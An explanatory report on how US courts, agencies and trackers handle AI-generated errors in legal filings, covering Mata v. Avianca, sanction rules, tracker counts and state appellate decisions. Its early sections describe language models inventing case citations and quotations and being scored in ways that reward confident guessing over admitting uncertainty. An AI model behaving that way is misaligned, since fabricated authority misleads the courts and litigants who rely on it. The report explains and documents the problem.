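# How consistently US state courts and agencies respond to AI errors

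## How AI errors reach courts and agencies, and who can penalise them

Since 2023, lawyers, people without lawyers, judges and public officials in the United States have copied errors into official documents from text written by generative AI systems such as ChatGPT. The best-known error is citing a court case that does not exist. American lawyers argue largely by citing earlier decisions, so a judge who trusts an invented one may decide a dispute based on a ruling that no court made.

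Judges have mostly responded to AI errors with powers they already had. Each state runs its own courts, writes its own rules of procedure and licenses its own lawyers, and the federal courts are a separate system. The same mistake can therefore go unpunished for one person and lead to another losing their licence. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) reviewed the federal decisions on lawyers and found the judges' approach inconsistent even though they were all applying the same rule, whereas state judges work under dozens of different rules.

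### Why a language model produces sources that do not exist

A language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and produces new text that fits them. Unless its makers have connected it to a database, it does not look anything up. When a user asks for a precedent, it generates text in the form of a citation (two party names, a volume, a page, a year), whether or not the decision exists. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for false content that a generative AI system presents as true, such as a citation to a decision that does not exist.

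In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace language models' false statements to both stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the model learns from raw text. They prove that a model's error rate in writing only valid statements is at least roughly twice its error rate in the easier job of sorting statements into valid and invalid. Models rarely make spelling errors because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Case citations seem similar to birthdays, because no one can work out from the facts of an accident the volume and page where a court's opinion on it appears.

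Later training ought to teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know". A model that always guesses when unsure therefore outscores an equally able one that abstains. Human raters also encourage guessing, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), because they often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one.

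Connecting the model to a legal database reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that do this. Those tools are older than today's models, so the rates may have fallen since.

### Three kinds of error

Imagine a tenant who sues her landlord for the return of a deposit, and a brief that her lawyer has drafted with a chatbot.

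- **Fabricated authority** is a cited case, statute or other source that does not exist. The brief relies on *Pell v. Larkmoor Apartments*, and no court ever decided a case of that name.
- **False quotation** attributes words to a real source that does not contain them. The brief cites a genuine decision on deposits and quotes from it the sentence "a late refund is no refund", which the judges never wrote.
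- **Misrepresented authority** is a real source cited for something it does not say. The brief cites a genuine decision as proof that late landlords owe triple the deposit, when that decision concerned a shop lease and never mentioned penalties.

Anyone with a legal database can find the *Pell* error in a minute. Somebody has to read the case to find the other two errors, and it may take a trained reader to spot misrepresentation. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of a person who has lost a federal case against a government department and asks whether the time to appeal is 30 days. An answer of "yes" can cite a real federal rule that sets 30 days, but the next paragraph of the rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

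Lawyers also misrepresented cases long before chatbots existed. In 2013 a federal appeals court admonished but did not sanction a lawyer who had used ellipses to change a ruling's meaning. Judges who find a misrepresentation of legal authority today often cannot tell whether it came from a machine or a person.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

The first case to bring the problem wide attention was a personal injury suit in the federal trial court in Manhattan. Roberto Mata said that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on an Avianca flight to New York. He sued in state court, and the airline moved the case to federal court and asked the judge to dismiss it as too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on claims from international flights. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. He practised in state courts and his firm's research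 service gave limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine". He first asked it to argue the point, and it cited no cases. When he then asked for cases, it generated some.

Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the paper and filed it on 1 March 2023 without reading any of the cases it cited. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. Neither man withdrew the paper. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, searched for the cases himself, failed to find several, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca got extra time by falsely claiming to be on vacation. On 25 April he filed an affidavit, written by Schwartz, that attached ChatGPT's text as if it came from real decisions.

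Judge Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, examined one of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. It purported to come from the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, whose clerk confirmed that it was not authentic. It begins as a claim over one man's death and becomes another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. It contains all three kinds of error: it cites several cases that do not exist, attributes to one genuine Supreme Court decision a quotation that is not in it, and cites another for a point about bankruptcy that the decision never discusses.

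On 4 May Castel issued an order to show cause, which requires the recipient to explain why the court should not impose a sanction. Schwartz first admitted the truth on 25 May. On 22 June Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly, and ordered them to write to Mata and to each real judge named as the author of a fake opinion.

The judge wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had owned up soon after Avianca's brief or the April orders. Because he was acting on his own initiative, the law of his circuit required him to find subjective bad faith, which sloppy research alone would not have established. He found it in the lawyers' misleading statements and in their "conscious avoidance", which means strongly suspecting a fact and deliberately not confirming it. He set the amount of the penalty after weighing their remorse, their clean records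 and the publicity they had already suffered.

Other courts have since cited the decision hundreds of times, and UNC Law Library put the number of recorded US cases at 1,058 by June 2026.

### What courts and disciplinary bodies can do

Castel relied mainly on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, a lawyer or self-represented party who signs a court paper certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the claims. Castel held that a fake opinion "is not 'existing law'".

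Either the opposing side or the judge can start the process that leads to a sanction. The opposing side must first serve its motion on the signer and wait 21 days, a "safe harbour" in which the signer can avoid the sanction by withdrawing or correcting the paper. If the judge instead issues an order to show cause, withdrawing the paper gives no automatic protection. Federal appeals courts disagree about what a judge who issues such an order must find. Some require only that the signer behaved unreasonably, while others, including the one above Castel's court, require bad faith. The sanction may go no further than deterrence requires, and the judge can choose among a reprimand, compulsory training, striking the paper, a fine and a report to the disciplinary authorities. Rule 11 does not allow judges to fine clients for legal arguments their lawyers made.

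This much latitude is deliberate. As Rodriguez recounts, judges rarely used the original 1938 rule. The Supreme Court made sanctions mandatory in 1983, critics complained that this discouraged lawyers from making novel arguments, and in 1993 the Court made sanctions discretionary again.

States have their own versions. In California, the signature of a lawyer or unrepresented party carries a similar certification under section 128.7 of the Code of Civil Procedure, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee explains. From 1 January 2027, California lawyers must also personally verify every citation they file (Carolino, 2026, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use*). New York's equivalent is Part 130 of its court rules. *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* (Paykin, 2026) lists four further New York powers, including a statute that makes a lawyer who intentionally deceives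 a court guilty of a misdemeanour and liable for triple damages.

Appellate courts can strike a defective brief, and federal ones can order a party to pay damages for a frivolous appeal. Appellate courts can also use sanctions available to trial courts. In January 2026, a New York appellate court used Part 130 to sanction both a lawyer and a litigant because of 23 fabricated cases.

Besides the written rules, courts have inherent power, the authority a court has simply because it is a court. Federal judges need to find bad faith before using it to sanction a lawyer. Contempt is narrower because it punishes disobedience of an order, so it can apply when a judge has already ordered the parties to check their citations.

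Disciplinary bodies deal only with lawyers, and their penalties last beyond the case. Colorado's disciplinary judge suspended one lawyer for a year and a day over false citations from ChatGPT. New York's conduct rules forbid lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of law. A lawyer who believed an AI's false statement has not done this, but may still have broken the duty of competence.

| Power | Lawyers | Self-represented litigants | Usual trigger |
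|---|---|---|---|
| Signature rules (Rule 11, section 128.7, Part 130) | Yes | Yes | No reasonable inquiry; in some federal courts, bad faith |
| Appellate rules on briefs and appeals | Yes | Yes | Defective brief or frivolous appeal |
| Inherent power | Yes | Yes | Bad faith, in federal courts |
| Contempt | Yes | Yes | Disobeying an order |
| Federal cost-shifting statute (28 U.S.C. § 1927) | Yes | No | Needlessly multiplying proceedings |
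| New York's deceit statute (Judiciary Law § 487) | Yes | No | Intent to deceive |
| Professional discipline | Yes | No | Breach of conduct rules |

Lawyers most fear losing the right to practise, but that threat does not apply to self-represented litigants, who account for about 60% of the recorded US cases in UNC Law Library's figures.

### Where agencies stand

A state agency has only the powers that legislation gives it, and it can encounter AI errors in four roles. One is deciding disputes, such as those over unemployment benefits or utility rates, where agencies receive the same kinds of filings as courts. These agencies can disregard a bad citation, but not all of them can fine the person who filed it.

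An agency is an author when its staff or contractors put AI errors into a report or a decision. The signature rules do not cover published reports, so any pressure has to come from legislators, the press or a court that reviews the decision. An agency is a rule-maker when it tells other people how they may use AI. The State Bar of California, which regulates the state's lawyers, does this through practical guidance on generative AI. In May, Mohebbi and Brewer (2026) asked its trustees to approve an updated version (*Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*). Finally, an agency can be an enforcer against the companies that make AI systems. State attorneys general usually do this, often under consumer protection law.

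### One filing from signature to outcome

If the tenant's lawyer, Ward, files the brief in a state that has copied Rule 11 word for word, she certifies by signing it that she made an inquiry she never made. She has then breached the rule, even if no one has noticed yet.

The landlord's lawyer looks up *Pell* and cannot find it. He could phone Ward, who might quietly correct the brief, or serve a motion for sanctions, which would give her 21 days to correct it. Instead, he tells the judge in his reply, as Avianca's lawyers did. He does not mention the false quotation because he never read the quoted case.

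The judge may ignore *Pell* and decide the dispute on the remaining law, perhaps with a critical footnote, or she may order Ward to show cause. If she does, the outcome depends largely on Ward's answer. If Ward confesses at once, withdraws the brief and offers to pay for the landlord's wasted time, the judge probably could not sanction her under the bad-faith test. Under the reasonableness test the judge still could, and would have to decide whether a reprimand is enough or whether Ward should pay a fine, take a course and write to her client. The judge can separately choose to report Ward to the state's disciplinary body, which decides for itself whether to act.

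If the tenant had written the brief herself, the certification and the order to show cause would be the same. The judge might accept less as a "reasonable" inquiry from someone without legal training, and the court might be unable to collect a fine. She would have no law licence, so the judge could not report her to a licensing body. The judge could strike the brief, which might lose the tenant her case and so harm her far more than a fine would harm Ward.

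Only some of these paths leave a public record. If the judge disregards *Pell*, or the two lawyers settle the matter by telephone, nobody outside the case will learn that the brief cited an invented decision.

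## What the public trackers count

When a judge mentions an AI error in writing, the decision may be added to a tracker, a public list of such decisions. The best known is *AI Hallucination Cases*, run by Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis at HEC Paris, a business school, and at Sciences Po Paris, a university. According to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), Charlotin started the list in April 2025 because he was teaching a class on the limits of language models and realised how little data on hallucinations existed. In February 2026 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit cited his count of 239 cases involving American lawyers.

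### Which decisions get an entry

Charlotin adds a decision if the court discusses the use of AI in more than a passing remark and finds, or implies, that someone relied on hallucinated material. An accusation from the other side is usually not enough, though he includes some decisions in which a party alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it, which he describes as a judgement call. He does not try to cover every fake citation. The tenant's case would qualify if the judge wrote that Ward seems to have used a chatbot, even if Ward received no penalty, but not if she disregarded *Pell* without comment.

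Each entry gives the court, the date, who used the AI, which tool, the kind and number of errors, the outcome and any financial penalty. For *Mata*, Charlotin counts ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases.

The database's entry for the AI tool is usually vague. According to Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, "Implied" means that the court suspects AI but nobody has admitted using it. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October 2026 and found 587 US entries involving lawyers. Of these, 321 were labeled "Implied", 145 were labeled "Unidentified" and 117 named a tool, most often ChatGPT. More than half of the lawyer entries therefore rest on a judge's inference from the errors.

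That inference is usually reasonable because invented cases were rare before chatbots, but they did exist. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes a made-up citation in a federal case from 2009 and reports that the researchers' checking software found more than ten mistaken citations in briefs filed before 2022. Trackers can also attribute errors to AI when the court did not. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) describes a smaller tracker that listed a Nebraska case as an AI incident, although the lawyer denied using AI and the court never established where the fake citations came from.

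The trackers also include many entries with no recorded sanction. Only 116 of Vaquill's 587 lawyer entries record a professional sanction, and 158 record a sum of money, which may be a fine or the other side's legal fees. Many of the rest are warnings, or orders to show cause whose result Charlotin may not yet have recorded.

Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. Among the 50 entries dated 19 to 29 May 2026, he credits an outside person or service for 22, including 12 from one contributor, Jesse Schaefer. Four of the 19 US state decisions in that batch come from Florida appeal courts, and another contributor, Christian Silva, supplied three of them. A state can therefore look worse simply because someone there reports cases. *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) recommends caution about the finer numerical detail, since Charlotin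 does not openly document how he collects the data.

The list has grown quickly. Cronkite News (2025) reported 486 cases worldwide in October 2025, 324 of them from the United States. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 by late December. The total was 2,184 on 12 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, and Robert put it at 2,334 on 23 November.

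Some of this growth comes from Charlotin finding older decisions. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gives a total of 2,203 cases for what appears to be the same database, 1,264 of them from 2026. That leaves 939 from earlier years, over 200 more than the database held at the end of 2025. Counts for the most recent months will therefore tend to be too low, which may explain part of the fall in quarterly counts during 2026.

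### Why three lists disagree about the states

Lexis and Westlaw, the two main commercial databases of American law, put a warning on decisions that cite or discuss false authorities. They saw the need for it in *Mata*, where Judge Castel attached the invented *Varghese* opinion to his own. Both companies at first loaded the fake opinion's full text, with links that led to more invented cases, but within days they replaced the text with an image of the opinion.

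On 5 June 2026, UNC Law Library counted the decisions with these warnings and compared the total with Charlotin's US figures from the start of that month.

| List | All US cases | Federal | State | State share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | 1,058 | about 720 | about 340 | 32% |
| Lexis | 889 | 673 | 216 | 24% |
| Westlaw | 797 | 645 | 152 | 19% |

*The Lexis and Westlaw state figures include US territories.*

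The three lists differ mostly in how many state cases they include. Lexis has 93% as many federal cases as Charlotin and Westlaw has 90%, but for state cases the figures are 64% and 45%.

Part of the reason is that the lists serve different purposes. Lexis and Westlaw want to stop readers from mistaking an invented case for a real one, so they flag decisions that contain the false citation. If a judge complains about invented cases without naming any, Lexis and Westlaw may have nothing to flag, but Charlotin could still include the decision. Westlaw's notice attributes the citations to AI tools, while the new Lexis notice mentions only citations that nobody can verify.

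The companies can also flag only documents they carry, whereas Charlotin accepts documents from anyone. This probably explains much of the gap in state cases, because commercial coverage of state courts is thinner. UNC Law Library gets its counts by searching for the wording of the companies' notices, and both companies had recently changed that wording or were about to. Westlaw's change broke the librarian's own automatic alert.

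Statements about particular states are therefore unreliable. If the cases were spread evenly over the fifty states, Charlotin's list would have about seven per state and Westlaw's about three. A handful of decisions or the choice of list could move a state from the bottom of a ranking to the middle.

In principle, comparing the lists could show how many decisions all of them miss. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, then checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Similarly, if two lists have *a* and *b* cases, and *m* cases appear on both, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *m*. Suppose 200 of the 216 state cases on Lexis also appear among Charlotin's 340. The estimate would be 340 × 216 / 200, or about 367, which is only 11 more than the two lists contain together. But the method assumes that each list misses cases independently of the other. If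 both lists miss the orders of most state trial judges, the estimate will be far too low. Adding more trackers doesn't solve this, because they share data. Liu and colleagues, for example, compiled over 1,000 filings partly by merging Charlotin's data with their own.

### How an error becomes an entry

An error appears on a tracker only if somebody notices it, a judge mentions it in writing, the court makes that writing available, and the tracker's keeper finds it. According to *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, cases are lost at each of these steps, even on a day when Charlotin's list gained 17 American decisions.

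The crudest errors are the most likely to be noticed and therefore counted. Of the 50 entries from late May 2026, 42 involve something fabricated, and only one records a misrepresented authority with no other error. Chatbots may mostly invent things, but it is at least as likely that a judge who cannot find one cited case reads the others more closely, while a brief full of real but misused cases arouses no suspicion.

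Fabrications may also be getting harder to spot. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, the newest being GPT-5.1 from late 2025. The oldest models mostly cited famous cases, with a median of over 500 later citations each. For GPT-4o models that median fell as low as 105, and newer models also put more citations in each document. Judges are less likely to recognise obscure cases, so they are less likely to notice when one does not exist. A failed database search does not prove that a case is fabricated, either. Liu and colleagues also collected appeal briefs from before ChatGPT, and about a tenth of the nearly 28,000 distinct citations in them were missing from CourtListener, a large free database of decisions.

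Once someone has noticed the error, the judge still has to write about it. In a state trial court the final document is often a very short judgment that gives the result and nothing else, as UW Law Library's *Why can't I find trial court judicial opinions?* explains. Fast-growing kinds of state litigation probably leave still less room for comment. NCSC's *Early data signals increased civil filings, decreased clearance rates in 2025*, based on about 20 states and territories, finds that contract and small claims cases account for nearly all the recent growth in civil filings. (NCSC is the National Center for State Courts, a non-profit organisation that supports them.)

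Availability is the weakest stage for state trial court decisions. These decisions do not bind other courts, so legal publishers have little reason to collect them. Some courts put full documents online, some list only what the parties filed, and others put nothing online, so a researcher may have to ask a clerk for copies. UW Law Library described this in 2022, and access may have improved in some places since. Jenkins Law Library notes that only selected trial court opinions are available in Pennsylvania, and Nevada Supreme Court Law Library says that appeal decisions are widely available but trial decisions are not.

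Even when a state trial court puts its documents online, researchers usually cannot search the text. The search form may accept a party's name, a date or a type of case, but not the word "ChatGPT". To find a decision about AI errors, a researcher would already have to know which case to look for. By contrast, the librarian at UNC got Castel's sanctions order from a commercial service about an hour after it appeared.

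Among the late-May entries, 22 of the 24 federal decisions come from trial-level courts. Only one of the 19 state decisions, from Tulsa County in Oklahoma, clearly does, and the label on one Delaware decision is ambiguous. Comparing federal with state responses using this list therefore mostly means comparing federal trial judges with state appeal judges, who do different work and often have different powers.

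Statisticians call this selection bias, meaning that the recorded cases are not a fair sample of all cases. It can make courts that behave identically look inconsistent. For example, two states could have the same judges and the same filings. In each, 400 briefs cite fabricated authority, someone notices 100 of them, and judges mention 40 in writing and fine the filer in 10 of those 40. The first state puts every order online in searchable form, and a tracker picks up 30 of them, including 8 fines. The second makes only appeal decisions available. People who were fined are more likely to appeal, so the tracker finds 5 cases there, 4 of them with fines. The first state then appears to have six times as many AI errors as the second and to fine 27% of offenders, compared with 80% in the second.

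### Who files the errors

Most of the recorded errors come from people without lawyers. Self-represented litigants accounted for 885 of the 1,492 US entries in October 2026, according to Vaquill, or 59%, a share close to UNC Law Library's June figure. In April 2026, 16 of 1,345 entries worldwide concerned judges, according to a later revision of *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025).

Self-represented litigants make up a much smaller share of litigants than of tracker entries, at least in federal court. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of about 2.8 million federal filings, found that the share of civil cases with a self-represented plaintiff rose from 11.33% before generative AI became widely available to 16.94% afterwards. The comparison is rough, because trackers also include defendants, appeals and state cases, but the difference is large. One likely reason is that people without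 lawyers seldom have access to a commercial legal database and may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. Lawyers may also be better at keeping their errors off the record, by withdrawing a filing in time or settling the matter by telephone.

The fullest account of the lawyers is *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (2025), by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford. She downloaded Charlotin's US entries on 9 October 2025 and kept those involving lawyers or paralegals. After she removed a duplicate and two entries that were about self-represented litigants, 114 cases remained, covering June 2023 to early October 2025. She then read the court orders and looked up the size of each firm. Some cases involved more than one firm or government office, so there were 129 in all.

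Half of these were lawyers working alone, and another 39.5% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. The rest were bankruptcies, family matters and similar cases. Courts identified the AI tool in 34 cases, and 18 of those involved a version of ChatGPT. Westlaw tools were next, with six.

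The 90% figure is better evidence of who appears in the record than of who makes the most mistakes. Pfefferkorn did not compare it with the share of court filings that small practices produce. If they file most of the briefs in the kinds of case that reach the database, they would account for most of its cases even if their error rate were average. Large firms may also catch more errors before filing, since they have more staff to check citations. The study cannot separate these explanations. Five lawyers appeared more than once, one of them four times in 30 days, so not every case involves a new offender.

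### How common the recorded errors are

Calculating an error rate requires the number of occasions on which an error could have occurred, and official caseload figures give a crude measure of that. According to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026), the federal trial courts received about 1.28 million filings in the three years to 30 June 2026, counting each criminal defendant separately. Charlotin's roughly 720 federal cases, nearly all from the same period, amount to about one for every 1,800 filings. Some of the 720 came from appeal and bankruptcy courts, so the rate for trial courts is a little lower.

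State courts receive far more cases than federal courts. They received 64.6 million in 2022, according to NCSC's *Court Statistics Project releases trial court caseload trends* (2024), and NCSC's *Annual Report 2025* gives a round figure of 70 million a year. Traffic cases made up about 46% of the total in 2024, according to the State Justice Institute's *Court Statistics Project Releases Data*. Excluding them leaves some 38 million cases a year, or more than 110 million over three years, compared with about 340 recorded errors. That is about one error for every 330,000 cases, a rate nearly 200 times lower than the federal rate.

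Part of the 200-fold gap arises because many state cases end without either side making a legal argument, as when a person sued over a debt never replies, and a case with no citations cannot contain a false one. The rest is probably due to the missing trial court decisions. The two causes cannot be separated with the available figures, so the gap does not show that people in state courts are 200 times more careful, and the state rate is close to useless as a measure of how often errors happen.

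Clio, which sells software to law firms, combines federal and state courts in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*. It compares 955 documented US cases of AI errors with roughly 40 million cases on the Docket Alarm database since January 2023, a rate of one error per 41,000 cases. Clio says the true rate is almost certainly higher because the documented cases include only errors that somebody caught.

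Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Pfefferkorn sounded more worried in December 2025, when she told Bloomberg Government that the problem "just is metastasizing in size". Both can be right, since a rare event can multiply quickly and stay rare. The caseload figures support Charlotin on recorded errors, and would still support him if the true number of errors were ten times the recorded number.

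A fairer test would compare the errors with the number of filings prepared using AI, but nobody knows that number. *The New Pro Se* offers a partial estimate for one group. Among federal civil rights and certain other complaints that self-represented plaintiffs wrote without a standard form, 13.9% showed signs of AI drafting, after allowing for how often the same test flagged older complaints. With AI use that common, the few hundred errors recorded each year could mean that most people check their citations, that most complaints cite few cases, or that most errors go unnoticed.

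## What state courts have done in individual cases

State courts have responded to AI errors with warnings, fines, dismissed appeals and, in the most severe cases, suspension from practice. Nearly all the decisions below come from appeals courts and state supreme courts, since few trial court orders reach the public. These decisions are probably harsher than usual, because publishers and reporters pick out the striking cases.

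### People without lawyers

The Colorado Court of Appeals gave one of the mildest responses in *Al-Hamim v. Star Hearthstone* (2024). A tenant who had sued his landlords appealed without a lawyer and filed a brief that mixed real citations with invented ones. When the judges ordered him to show cause, he admitted that he had used AI and had not checked the result. They found that he had broken the appeal rules but imposed no sanction, because no Colorado appeal court had faced the problem before, the record did not suggest that he had previously filed false citations, and the landlords' lawyers had neither pointed out the fakes nor asked for fees. The judges warned that they might sanction lawyers and self-represented people who did the same in future.

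Missouri's Court of Appeals had been much harsher ten months earlier, when it imposed a $10,000 penalty in *Kruse v. Karlen* for 22 fabricated case citations and several misstatements of statutes. The New York Appellate Division's *Deutsche Bank National Trust Company v. LeTennier* (2026) lists *Kruse* as an attorney's case, but Karlen represented himself.

Two years later, courts were still responding very differently. *Pro Se AI Briefing Errors Met With Varying Outcomes* (Mealey's, 2026) describes how three state appeal courts dealt with self-represented people. One dismissed the action, another awarded the other side thousands of dollars in legal fees, and the third only issued a warning. In August 2026, a California appeal court ordered a husband and wife who had relied on invented authorities and quotations to pay their opponents' fees for the appeal, and left the trial court to set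 the amount (California Courts Newsroom, *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations*, 2026).

One of New York's four appellate departments has held that filing an unverified AI-drafted brief with false information is frivolous conduct and warrants a sanction, even when the filer has no lawyer. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* (2026) describes the ruling, which came in a child custody appeal, *Matter of Julien v. Arthur*.

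### Fines in California

In late 2025 California's appeal courts penalised four lawyers in under twelve weeks. The first and largest penalty came in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, an employment dispute (full opinion on FindLaw). The employee's lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, drafted his briefs, used ChatGPT to "enhance" them, and ran the results through other AI systems to catch mistakes. He filed the briefs without reading them. WisBlawg (2025), a law library blog at the University of Wisconsin, reported that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. The reply brief contained many more fabricated quotations, and some of the cited cases did not exist.

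Mostafavi told the court that he had not known AI could invent legal sources. He apologised, but argued that the errors were isolated, that his legal points were sound, and that the court should let him correct the briefs. The judges accepted that he had not intended to deceive them, but said that a lawyer must read the authorities he cites and that the press had been discussing the problem for years. They also found his arguments wrong on the merits and the appeal frivolous.

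To set the penalty, the judges looked to a 2013 decision that had put recent penalties for frivolous appeals at $6,000 to $12,500, generally based on what such an appeal costs the court. They chose $10,000 and called it "conservative", because Mostafavi had shown remorse and had not acted deliberately. They ordered him to send the opinion to his client and directed the court clerk to send it to the State Bar.

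The opposing lawyers asked for their fees, but the court awarded none. They had not told the court about the fabrications, which they seem to have learned of only from the judges' order to show cause. They had also filed no statement of what the appeal had cost them. The law firm FBT Gibbons, in *California Appellate Courts Remind Practitioners to Avoid Citing AI Hallucinations*, advises lawyers who spot an opponent's fabrications to tell the court or risk losing the chance to recover fees.

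Three weeks after *Noland*, the court in *People v. Alvarez* fined a criminal defence lawyer $1,500 after he cited one nonexistent case and misrepresented two real ones. He admitted that he had not verified cases supplied by AI.

In the California Court of Appeal case *Schlichter v. Kennedy* (2025), Jeffrey Grotke cited four nonexistent cases across two filings. The judges ordered him to produce copies within five days, and on the sixth day he sent real cases with the same names but different volumes and pages. None supported the points he had made. He had cited one for the rights of a life tenant, a person entitled to use a property until death, but the real case never mentions life tenants.

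Grotke swore that the errors were "entirely clerical in nature". At the hearing he conceded that he had used AI to reorganise one of the briefs, then suggested that time pressure, a reused template or jumbled text might have caused the mistakes. When the judges asked why a citation dated 1865 had not made him curious, he said that he should probably use glasses. They did not believe him, because a typing error changes a digit or two and his citations were completely different from the real ones. Grotke had proposed a sanction of $500, but the judges imposed $1,750 without explaining the amount and notified the State Bar.

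In *Shayan v. Shakib* (2025), a California Court of Appeal case, Fahim Farivar's brief attributed invented quotations to real decisions. It also quoted a judge's remarks from a hearing in a different case, with ellipses replacing the words that would have revealed this. The opposing side found the errors and asked the court to strike the brief and dismiss the appeal. Farivar denied using AI. He said he had given his staff a draft with "placeholders" for quotations, and that a few had accidentally stayed in.

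The judges decided they did not need to know whether AI was involved, because a lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for its accuracy. Relying on staff without legal training to find the right quotations carried a similar risk to relying on a chatbot. They acknowledged that most of the false quotations did not make the law look more favourable to Farivar's client. They struck the brief, gave the client ten days to file a corrected one, reported Farivar to the State Bar and fined him $7,500. They based the fine partly on the time they had spent checking and partly on his refusal to accept responsibility.

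In these four cases, the number of errors predicts the size of the penalty better than the lawyer's candor does, although none of the courts said that it was charging by the item. The fine works out at $500 for each invented or misrepresented case in *Alvarez*, about $440 for each invented case in *Schlichter*, and no more than $480 for each false quotation in *Noland*. Farivar listed ten false quotations in his own defence, so he paid up to $750 for each. FBT Gibbons concluded that the lawyers who paid less had been more candid, but in *Schlichter* Grotke paid about a sixth of Mostafavi's penalty after giving an explanation that the judges rejected.

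In June 2026 another California panel reviewed a penalty that a San Francisco trial judge had imposed. Because the lawyers appealed, the decision, *Quinteros v. Harbor Distributing*, gives a rare public view of a state trial court's response. Their firm had filed two overlapping class actions, and a contract lawyer wrote its opposition to the defence's request to pause the second. According to *Sanctions*, a post on a blog about Californian attorneys' fees, he denied using AI, although the brief cited nonexistent cases and cited real ones for points they did not support.

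The blog post *Quinteros v. Harbor Dist. Co* (2026) recounts that the trial judge found eight fabricated quotations. He said that if a chatbot had produced them, they were "more insidious" than invented cases, because false words attached to a real case are harder to detect. One of the firm's lawyers apologised and said that everyone was embarrassed. The judge replied that he thought it was the worst misconduct by a lawyer he had seen as a judge, and ordered the firm's lead attorneys to pay $5,000 to the opposing party and $1,000 to the court.

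The appeal panel upheld the full $6,000. It rejected the lawyers' argument that the judge had denied them the safe harbour, because they had not raised this in the trial court and could have withdrawn the brief before the hearing. It also held them responsible for checking the contract lawyer's work. In September the California Supreme Court refused to review the decision or remove it from the published reports, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *Calif. Supreme Court Lets Stand Attorney Sanctions for AI Hallucinations* (2026).

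Dollar figures alone can mislead. In *Howell Management Services v. Rota*, a California appeal court awarded a much larger sum, about $59,000 to the opponent and $15,000 to the court, but AI errors in the briefs were only part of the reason. *Appeal Sanctions*, a post on the same fees blog, explains that the appeal, which challenged three orders, was also frivolous.

### Oregon's price list

Oregon's Court of Appeals is unusual in having published a set penalty for each type of error. In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC* (December 2025), a lawyer's brief contained two fabricated citations and one false statement of law attributed to a real case. The judges surveyed penalties elsewhere, including $1,000 in Illinois, $2,500 in Georgia (the most its appeals court's rule allowed) and $10,000 in *Noland*. They then set penalties of $500 for each fabricated citation and $1,000 for each made-up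 quotation or misstated rule of law, which came to $2,000 in this case.

The lawyer had apologised but had not clearly explained what happened, and the judges saw little reason to think he would not do it again without a sanction. They called the sanction reasonable for what seemed to be a first offence. His clients could still file a new brief. If they kept him as their lawyer, he would have to certify that he had not used generative AI to draft it, had read every source, and had verified that each one existed.

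Chief Judge Lagesen, who wrote the opinion, declined to use the word "hallucination". She thought the word made the problem sound like a malfunction, when a generative AI system produces nonexistent law "in accordance with its design".

The first real test of the price list was *Doiban v. OLCC* in March 2026. The lawyer, William Ghiorso, had filed 15 fabricated citations and nine fabricated quotations, so the formula called for a penalty of at least $16,500. The judges found that he had minimised the seriousness of the situation until he faced them in person (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). They nevertheless capped the penalty at $10,000, and the presiding judge noted Ghiorso's serious health problems, according to the ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases*.

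A month later, in *Williams v. Honl* (2026), the Oregon Court of Appeals ordered a party's lawyers to pay $8,044.25 towards the other side's fees and allowed them to file a new brief. *Oregon Lawyer Ordered To Pay Attorney Fees For Use Of AI* (Perez, 2026) describes this as the first Oregon appellate case to offer fees as an alternative to a fine payable to the court. The opponent in *Ringo* received nothing from the fine. The court has since issued a notice listing both fines and fees as possible sanctions, along with striking the filing and dismissing the appeal. The Oregon Judicial Department tells anyone who drafts with generative AI to verify that every case exists, that every quotation appears in the case cited, and that every paraphrase is a reasonable reading of it.

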